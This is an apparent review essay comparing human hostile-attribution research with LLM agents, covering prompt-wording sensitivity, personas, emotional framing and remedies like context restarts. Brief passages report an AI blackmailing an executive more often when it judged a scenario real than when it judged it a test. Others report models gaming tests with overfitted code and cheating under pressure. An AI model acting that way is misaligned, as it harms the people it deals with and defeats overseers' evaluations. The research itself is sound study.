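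For hostile attribution, these individual changes matter more than the average. An agent might blame 20 of 100 reviewers under either of two layouts, but a different 20 each time. Its overall level of suspicion would be the same, but which reviewers it came into conflict with would depend on the layout.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a related distortion from the phrasing of answer options. Under the usual probability scoring, several large open models scored higher in English than in Spanish, and the gap narrowed when the scoring accepted several phrasings of each option.

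### Whether newer models care less about form

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful alteration of each type, averaged over the tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with extra characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
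|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray quotation marks and blank lines badly disrupted the smallest model but hardly affected the two commercial ones. Typos harmed all four models about equally. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, though a model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. The "added context" includes personas and emotional phrases, so it changes more than the form of the question. Neither commercial model is current, and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning, which probably made it look worse.

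Later evidence is mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that larger models are still sensitive to wording, but it relies on studies from 2023 and 2024. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that score how well a recorded attempt carried out an instruction. Larger models were no less sensitive to rewordings of the instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

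By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what they would attend to first when, for example, rain is falling on a watercolour painting and on a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, each sampled four times, none of the four models tested showed a reliable shift in how often it put the living creature first. Wu and Shi's result on malice also held when they reworded the survey's instructions and statements. Of these tests, theirs is the closest to hostile attribution.

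On average, form therefore seems to matter less than it did in 2023, and an ordinary paraphrase often changes little. But *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that certain types of paraphrase shifted accuracy substantially and that pooling all types hid the effect.

### Relabelled options in moral dilemmas

Most of these tests have right answers, whereas a reviewer's motive is often unclear. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) examines a task with no agreed answer. A self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must choose between two outcomes in which different people or animals die. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier used such choices to describe models' moral preferences.

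Oh and Demberg found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" almost entirely reversed the apparent preferences of LLaMA-2-7B. With the new labels, it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. The order of the options in the original scenarios was also unbalanced. When a scenario set pets against humans, the choice that spared the pets came first about three-quarters of the time, so a model that tended to pick whichever option came first would seem to prefer pets. A test of hostile attribution could have the same flaw if it always listed "he dislikes me" first.

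Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and presented them in 16 forms, varying the labels, the order, the separators and a few phrases. Llama-3.1-70B, the most consistent of the four models in this test, gave the same answer under all 16 forms in only 12.6% of cases. This figure overstates the effect of form, because the models sampled their answers at random and nobody measured how much the answers varied when the same prompt was repeated. A model that picked its preferred option 88% of the time under every form would give 16 identical answers in about 13% of cases (0.88¹⁶).

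When the labels became (A) and (B) and also swapped places, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 52% of cases. Chance alone cannot explain this, because two random draws with the same odds between two options differ at most half the time on average. The change in form must have changed the odds.

The larger models were much more consistent when one option killed people and the other spared them. The form of the prompt had the most influence when the considerations were evenly balanced, as they are meant to be in ambiguous provocations.

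Oh and Demberg also cite a direct comparison with people by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), who gave models survey questions with typos and scrambled letters. People's answers are known to withstand such changes, but the models' answers shifted significantly. This is good evidence of a structural difference between those models and people, though the difference may be smaller in newer models.

### Small edits that change the meaning

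Wu and Shi cite *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) for the opposite claim. The researchers edited 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour. The edits changed few letters but a great deal of meaning, so they should be classed as new information. In all, 374 Americans rated either the originals or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each.

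| Original | Edit | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | "shame" becomes "shave" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner | "owner" becomes "key" | 3.36 to −0.47 | 3.64 to 3.74 |
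| Set traps to kill stray cats | "stray cats" become "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average. GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments, changed its ratings by only 1.25. The models mostly seem to have rated the familiar sentence rather than the edited one.

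Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise by similarity of text rather than meaning. That fits their own results but not the formatting results, because changing a separator leaves the text almost identical and so should have almost no effect. They also cite Garcia and colleagues (2024), who found that the framing of moral scenarios changed models' judgements more than people's. Models can therefore respond too strongly to one change and too weakly to another, and no general ranking of people and models by sensitivity to wording will predict both.

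The four models are several generations old, and the team chose edits that it expected models to miss. Some edits produced bizarre sentences that people disagreed about widely, such as one about a man who stops his wife "interacting with aliens". Gemma's strong response to a grudge shows that a newer model can use new information when a whole sentence states it. It doesn't show whether current models would notice a single changed letter, which matters for agents. An agent that reads "the reviewer can now merge this" as "the reviewer cannot merge this" will react to a rejection that never happened.

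### Personas in conflicts and bargaining

Giving a model a persona may change how it treats another person, even though the persona adds no facts about that person. Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, used ten vignettes about everyday conflicts from a questionnaire on violent behaviour. They told each model to answer as a person of a given race, age and American county, which made 1,080 combinations of persona and vignette. When choosing from ten responses, ranging from ignoring the other person to hitting him, all the models consistently chose the most passive ones, whatever the persona.

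Myers and Gao also measured the probability the models assigned to prewritten peaceful, non-violent and violent replies. The models differed sharply. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs gave the violent reply the highest probability 77% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 13% of the time. The persona also affected these probabilities. For example, the models assigned lower probabilities to violent replies from 15-year-olds than from older people, the reverse of what criminologists would expect.

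This is weak evidence for the hidden tendency towards violence that Myers and Gao infer from it. The probability of a ready-made sentence depends partly on how natural its phrasing is, the same weakness Hua and colleagues found in probability scoring. Averaging over several paraphrases, as Myers and Gao did, reduces this problem but does not remove it. A model may also assign a high probability to a violent reply from a certain character without being disposed to act that way itself.

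In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so rejecting an unfair offer means giving up money to retaliate. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, had 17 open models play with €40. Proposers chose between an even split and keeping €32. Responders always faced an offer of €8. A prompt gave each player one of five personalities, from considerate to ruthless.

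The personality assigned to the models strongly affected their offers as proposers. The share of fair offers fell from 91% at the considerate end to 17% at the ruthless end. Among human proposers grouped by their scores on a personality questionnaire, the share fell from 90% to 34%. The comparison is loose because the models were instructed to play a part and the people were not.

Responders' choices showed no such steady trend. They accepted the €8 in 69% of games with the most considerate personality, 92% with the middle one and 75% with the most ruthless. But as the prompted personality became more ruthless, their explanations steadily shifted from fairness towards gain, as expected.

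The models also differed widely around the average. Five accepted every offer, while the personality shifted some others in opposite directions. GPT-5.1, which Ferraz and colleagues tested separately, accepted every offer as a responder. As a proposer, it always made fair offers with the two most considerate personalities and never did with the other three.

### How words can change without conduct

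One reason for the gap is that Ferraz and colleagues asked the models for the decision first and the justification second. The justification came too late to affect the decision and only had to sound like the assigned character explaining it. If an agent instead writes "the reviewer despises me" before deciding what to do, that sentence can influence its decision.

A choice can also be harder to shift than a word. A model's probability of picking one of two options is

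*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where *z* measures how strongly it leans towards that option. As an invented example, suppose a persona changes *z* by 2 everywhere. A word that the model would have used half the time (*z* = 0) now appears 88% of the time. But a model that was 99% likely to accept the money (*z* = 4.6) is still 93% likely to accept it. The same push transforms the explanation and barely affects the choice. This would also account for the self-driving car results, where form mattered most when the options were closely matched.

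Making the persona more explicit can also change the choice. When Ferraz and colleagues spelled out what each personality implied for the game, such as that €8 is better than nothing, the responders' choices began to follow the personality, but their acceptance rates moved further from people's. A model's hostile explanation is evidence about what it might do, but researchers also need to record the action.

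### When a model says the scenario is real

A model's own words sometimes coincide with a large difference in its behavior. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) used the same blackmail scenario as the later steering experiments. In one version, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of runs where it said the scenario was a test.

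The human theory could explain why blackmail was more common when the model stated that the scenario was real, since nothing is at stake in a test. But the model generated the statement itself, so the correlation doesn't show that the statement led to blackmail. A run already heading towards blackmail may have been more likely to produce the statement, or some other feature of the run could have influenced both. Researchers could test whether the statement has an effect by inserting either "this is real" or "this is a test" into the model's reasoning at random and letting it continue.

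The finding is also dated. The released Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized this scenario as a test and did not blackmail anyone, so comparing its "real" and "test" runs would reveal little. Studying how believing a scenario is real affects newer models requires scenarios they find believable.

### What a fair comparison needs

Very few of these studies gave the same rewordings to people and to models. Schröder and colleagues did, but only for changes of meaning. Nobody gave people the misspelt questions from *Brittlebench*, so it is unclear how much of the models' 6 to 9 point loss would also appear in people. A fair test would give people and models the same set of rejection notices, including changes of information, role and form. Each person should see only one version, since someone who sees two will notice the difference and try to be consistent. Each model run should start in a new session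 for the same reason, and the order of the answers should vary.

Each version also needs several wordings. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether emotional objections made a model abandon its answer more often than plain ones. An earlier study by the same team had found the odds four times higher after an emotional objection in a small Llama model. The effect disappeared when the team averaged over five paraphrases of each kind of objection, which showed that the model had been responding to particular sentences rather than to emotion.

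Finally, researchers need repeated answers to each wording, because a model can answer the same prompt differently by chance. If *p*ᵥ is the probability of a hostile explanation under wording *v*, the variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen wording has two parts:

total variance = variance of *p*ᵥ across wordings + average of *p*ᵥ(1 − *p*ᵥ).

Romanou and colleagues found that up to half of the variation in a model's correctness came from it answering the same question correctly in one form and incorrectly in another. They ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of form from chance, and they treat that share as an upper limit on the effect of form.

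Suppose an agent gives a hostile explanation 10% of the time under one wording of the rejection and 30% under another. A researcher who samples one answer to each wording will see them differ 34% of the time. If the true rate were 20% under both wordings, the answers would still differ 32% of the time, so a single pair is almost no evidence that the wording matters. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, the researcher needs about 60 answers to each wording. A study of people needs about as many, but each answer has to come from a different person, and differences in their histories add variation.

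## Which human remedies work on models

When two colleagues fall out, their manager may tell them to sleep on it, suggest that nobody meant any harm, help them calm down, or move one of them to another team. Each remedy acts on a different part of human threat appraisal. If the same process describes agents, the remedies should work on them for the same reasons. A remedy that works for another reason may still help a developer, but it isn't evidence that the human model fits agents.

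### Sleeping on it

Waiting helps people partly because their arousal fades and partly because it gives them time to reappraise what happened. A pause alone has neither effect on an agent, so it should leave the agent's suspicion unchanged.

A developer may still find that agents behave better after an overnight pause, probably because something else changed. The program may have compacted the context, started a new session, or loaded a message explaining where the missing file went. Any of these changes would have worked just as well after a one-second pause.

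### Teaching children to think of accidents

Attribution retraining tries to change hostile interpretations directly. Typically, a therapist discusses ambiguous provocations with a small group of children and encourages them to question their first explanation and look for signs that the other child meant no harm. *Can Self-Persuasion Reduce Hostile Attribution Bias in Young Children?* (van Dijk, Thomaes and colleagues, 2018) cites a review by Wilson and Lipsey that found such programmes had a small average effect on aggression (0.26). But the programmes also teach anger management and problem-solving, so nobody knows how much the retraining contributes.

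To test retraining on its own, the team selected 83 Dutch children aged 4 to 8 who often attributed hostile intent to others. About half recorded a video message, supposedly for pupils at other schools, explaining why a child who knocks over someone's block tower might not have meant to. The others only described the same stories. Each child later discovered that a toy they had chosen as a gift was missing, and heard that the previous child had probably taken it. They then picked ten stickers for that child from a box that included some torn ones.

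The children who had argued for innocent explanations made fewer hostile attributions in new stories. A second experiment with 121 children had the same result, and listening to an adult argue for such explanations worked equally well. But the effects on aggression were small in both experiments, and only one of four was significant.

Computerised training has a similar problem. A program shows people many ambiguous faces or situations and steers them towards a harmless interpretation. *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias* (AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 randomised studies with 1,449 participants. The training reduced hostile interpretations (*d* = −0.62) and had a smaller effect on aggression (*d* = −0.28). However, interpretations changed significantly only on measures that resembled the training, and aggression changed significantly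 only when participants rated themselves, perhaps because they had guessed what the researchers hoped to find. On other measures of aggression, the effect dropped to zero when the team excluded one study with an exceptionally large result. AlMoghrabi and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to use the training as a treatment for aggression.

People can evidently learn to give kinder explanations without becoming noticeably less aggressive.

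### Training a belief into a model

A developer can try to change a model's interpretations with an instruction or further training. The effects of further training seem to spread more widely in models than the effects of bias training do in people. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, took their predictions from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's account, a core belief such as "I am incapable" influences how a person reacts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try.

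The team had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, with about 340 reactions expressing each of six beliefs: worthless, unlovable, incapable and their opposites. They trained separate copies of ten open models, each on the reactions for one belief. Then they gave each copy a questionnaire that offered six possible replies to every situation, one per belief, and counted the reply with the highest average probability per token as the model's choice. On types of question that were not in the training data, the share of replies expressing the trained belief rose from 17% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model. On questions about why an event had happened, the share rose by 10 to 24 percentage points.

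The training also changed some behaviour. Models trained to believe they were incapable answered as many factual questions correctly as models trained to believe they were capable. But when "I don't know" was an option, they chose it three to six times as often on questions that both versions could answer. They were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told an answer was wrong.

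The resemblance to the human case is partly superficial, though this looks like better support for a human theory than the human bias training provides. To see how much of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B depended on the situation, Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after a neutral prompt. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. So most of the training's effect in this model was a general preference for certain replies, whatever had happened, whereas attribution retraining is supposed to change how a child interprets a particular bump or spilled drink.

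The beliefs were also about the self rather than other people's motives. The belief closest to suspicion was "unlovable", and models trained on it expected only slightly worse treatment from others than models trained on the other negative beliefs did. Wu and colleagues did not test whether contrary evidence changes a trained belief, which matters a lot for an agent that may be wrong about a colleague.

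An instruction takes less effort and is often enough. Stating the belief in the prompt reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. For a suspicious agent, the closest equivalent of the children's video would be an instruction to write two innocent explanations before it acts. The explanations become part of its context, and in the earlier experiments on opinions, a model's own previous answer influenced it more than the user's view did. If that also holds for motives, an agent should respond better to writing the explanations than to reading them, whereas the Dutch children did equally well either way.

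### Relaxation exercises for GPT-4

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known attempt to calm a model in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. They gave GPT-4 the 20-item state half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Each item, such as "I am tense", scores from 1 to 4, for a total of 20 to 80. GPT-4 answered the items with no text before them, after a first-person account of a traumatic event, or after such an account followed by a relaxation exercise.

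| Text before the questionnaire | Average score | Usual label for a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | No or low anxiety |
| Traumatic story | 67.8 | High |
| Traumatic story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | Moderate |

The relaxation exercises removed a little under two-thirds of the increase. (The 25 individual scores in the article actually average 45.3, just inside the "high" range.) A military story raised the score most, to 77.2, and was the hardest to counteract. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because an essay on two-chamber parliaments raised the score less than any of the traumatic stories, and a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than any of the exercises.

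GPT-4's scores therefore respond to relaxation exercises, as people's do, but probably for a different reason. A breathing exercise slows a person's breathing, which may relax them. GPT-4 does not breathe, yet an exercise about noticing one's body worked about as well as a general one. The most effective exercise was one GPT-4 had written to suit chatbots. These results fit a simpler explanation, that the model gave the answers a person in the text would probably give after a disaster, or after a disaster followed by soothing words.

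The procedure makes a lasting mood even less likely as an explanation. Each of the 20 items went to GPT-4 in a separate request that began with a fresh copy of the story and any exercise, so no anxiety carried over from one question to the next. Ben-Zion and colleagues call "state anxiety" a metaphor for the model's answers.

Even in a continuous session, answers like these would be weak evidence of how a model behaves. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how aversive a task was before and after using a tool. Their ratings fell more when the tool was described as bringing relief, in words such as "strain" and "recalibrate", than when the description was plainly technical. A model may report feeling better because the text implies that it should.

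A model's choices can also change without a matching change in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered a model along a "pain" direction in its internal activity and offered it buttons for relief, some of which caused harm. The steering led to more harmful choices, as did steering along some other directions. After pressing a harmful button, the model mentioned pain in 5.8% of its reports with the steering on and 15.2% when it reported on the same text with the steering off. An anxiety questionnaire would have missed the change in choices or even suggested the opposite.

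### Whether emotional text changes choices

Before Ben-Zion's study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023) reported that anxious text made GPT-3.5 give more prejudiced answers and changed how it explored its options in a simple choice task. A calming text would be useful if such effects were common in agents, but later results conflict.

In *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making*, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought groceries on a fixed budget before and after reading traumatic stories. Across 2,250 runs, the stories made the baskets less healthy for all three models at every budget. These effects (*d* from −1.07 to −2.05) are hard to compare with the much smaller ones in human studies, because *d* divides the difference by the spread of results, and repeated runs of one model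 usually vary much less than a group of people does.

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents write a scene that evoked an emotion without naming it, then play a gambling task that psychologists also use with people. Two decks of cards pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay $50 and come out ahead. Over 100 draws, emotion on average made no reliable difference to how well the agents learned to choose the better decks.

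Anger changed some early choices. In the simplest agent design, it led Qwen2.5-7B to pick the same deck three times in a row about 11 rounds sooner than in the neutral condition, but GPT-OSS-20B did so later. Neither change consistently improved or worsened play. These results may differ from the grocery study's partly because each draw adds its result to the context, so dozens of wins and losses soon dilute the effect of a single emotional scene. The models were also much smaller.

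Calm wording may lower performance. *Under Pressure* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, programming tasks with eight emotional framings and 20 runs of each. With the calm framing, the model never used language that suggested a shortcut and never produced overfitted code, meaning code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. But it solved the task in only one run. With a framing that stressed approval, it passed the visible tests in 10 runs, one of them with overfitted code. A framing that pressed for visible success produced shortcut language in 11 runs and overfitted code in three. With so few runs on one small model, these results at most suggest that an agent may cheat less simply because it gets less done.

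Further training can calm a model's tone more thoroughly than a prompt. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found that Google's Gemma and Gemini models expressed distress under repeated difficulty more than other model families did. Training Gemma on 280 pairs of responses, with the preferable one marked in each pair, cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3% without reducing its capabilities. The effect also held for other question types and longer conversations. But tone is a poor guide to conduct, since the desperate Claude wrote methodically while it cheated. The best evidence that calming a model can improve its conduct still comes from steering towards the "calm" vector, which changes the model's internal activity directly rather than through soothing text.

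### Starting again with an edited context

An agent can restart with a context that doesn't mention a quarrel, whereas a person who moves to another team still remembers it. There is good evidence that restarting this way helps with ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once.

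The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then stick with it. Their best runs were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Removing the randomness from the models' word choices hardly helped, because tiny differences in an early reply could change where the conversation went.

For two models, the team also tried several ways of repeating the information. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

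| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as one list, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In both the second and fourth rows, the model sees the complete list just before its final answer. In the fourth row, its context also includes the earlier conversation, and it scores 14 to 18 points lower. That gap roughly measures how much better a restart works than a reminder. It also fits the earlier finding that errors can keep influencing a model after it has recognised them.

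Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. The wording of that request matters when the agent is suspicious, because a summary of "the situation" could carry its accusation into the new conversation. A list of what the user said and what the log showed leaves the accusation out.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, and reports that a method for closing the gap reduced the drop considerably. A consolidated restart should help under either explanation, since it removes the old answers and states the request more clearly.

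### What a fresh start throws away

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on five models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the instructions came in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, Luna's score fell by 0.14 and Grok's by 0.16, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4o.

The team then replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (51%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (15%). The success rate on these tasks rose from 69% to 75%, a far smaller gain than the 51% figure suggests. Some of the changes in both directions must be chance, because a model can answer differently when it runs again.

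Removing the replies helped most on tasks that required calling software tools, where scores rose by 0.22. Scores fell by 0.13 on programming tasks, possibly because the deleted replies included useful drafts. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.15 overall, while the other four models gained. Replacing each reply with filler of the same length worked equally well on a matched set of conversations, so the benefit didn't come from having less text to read.

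Deleting only the harmful replies would be better, but they are hard to identify in advance. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. On average, 32% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% did harm. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it would help, and the team could tell which replies mattered only by rerunning the conversation and scoring the outcome.

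Restarting a suspicious agent with a clean context removes an accusation that may be wrong, but it may also erase the record of a half-finished repair, a promise to another agent, or the only log entry showing that the accused agent really did delete a file. Without that entry, the restarted agent may treat a saboteur like any other agent. Someone who forgives a colleague can stay careful around them, but a restarted agent has no reason to be careful unless the developer keeps the evidence.

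### Adding a mood that fades

A fresh start removes an agent's reaction all at once, whereas people usually calm down gradually. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* describes an attempt to build gradual change into an agent. A small program stored a numerical mood outside a 7-billion-parameter model, updated it after each turn and described it in the next prompt. The mood had three dimensions, but the paper analyzed only valence, which is how pleasant the mood was.

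Write *a*ₜ for the valence at turn *t*, *s*ₜ for the sentiment of the latest exchange, as scored from its words, and *u*ₜ for the most recent change in valence. The update rule is

*u*ₜ₊₁ = μ*u*ₜ + (1 − μ)(*s*ₜ − *a*ₜ),

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + *u*ₜ₊₁,

where μ is the inertia. With μ = 0, the mood jumps straight to the latest sentiment. With a larger μ, it tends to keep moving the way it was already going and responds more slowly to new text.

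As an invented example, suppose an insult has left the valence steady at −0.6 and everything after that is neutral (*s* = 0).

| Inertia | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns | After 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| μ = 0.8 | −0.48 | −0.29 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| μ = 0.95 | −0.57 | −0.51 | −0.43 | −0.34 |

The middle row looks like someone calming down until the fourth turn, when the mood becomes slightly cheerful although nothing pleasant has happened. The mood overshoots neutral because it has momentum, like a swing passing its lowest point.

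The model went through a 25-turn philosophical conversation that became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The study compared it with a stateless agent, which had no stored mood. The study counted a recovery if valence rose above zero at any point after its lowest value. It also measured hysteresis, which means that a state depends on the path to it as well as on present conditions. For example, a person may respond cheerfully to a neutral remark before a quarrel and sullenly after it. The measure of hysteresis was the area between the curves of the mood's fall and return.

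| Agent | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0 | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

The stateless agent's valence stayed near zero throughout, so it had almost nothing to recover from, and its measured failure to recover is misleading. The agent with the highest inertia did fail to recover, as its mood stayed negative for the rest of the conversation even though the other speaker had made peace.

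Developers can therefore give an agent a mood that lingers and fades, but there is no evidence that this improves its conduct. The study scored the mood variable, not whether the agent did its work well or treated the other speaker fairly. Too much inertia could easily make conduct worse, for example by keeping an agent resentful after an apology, which most developers would want to avoid. The rule also updates the mood by turns rather than hours, so an idle week would leave it unchanged.
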